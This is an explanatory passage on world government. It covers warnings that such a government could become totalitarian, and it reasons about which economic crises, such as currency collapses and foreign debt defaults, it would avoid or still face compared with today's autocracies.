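A world government could also form peacefully, for example to control pandemics or dangerous AI. Caplan warned that turning to world government to prevent other catastrophes could lead to totalitarianism. People harmed by a world government's policies would also have no other country to move to, according to an article for the Cato Institute. 80,000 Hours agrees there is a danger but thinks some global problems may need strong international institutions, and it has not decided how to weigh the two risks.

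A world government would face fewer kinds of economic crisis than autocracies do today. Currency collapses and capital flight happen because money can leave a country. With one government and one currency, investors could not move their money out of its reach, and there would be no foreign lenders to cut off its credit. Two of the main kinds of crisis in Pavlova's data, currency crises and defaults on foreign debt, would largely disappear. Banking crises, recessions and food shortages could still happen, and the government could still cause inflation by printing money.

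But outsiders have also rescued autocracies, as they did in Egypt, Laos and Kazakhstan, and emigration took many discontented people out of Venezuela and Cuba. A world government in a deep recession would have no friendly power to lend it money or soldiers, and its angriest citizens would have nowhere to go. It also could not blame foreigners for the crisis, as Turkey's government did in 2018. Its provincial governors and commanders could still break away and become new outside rivals.
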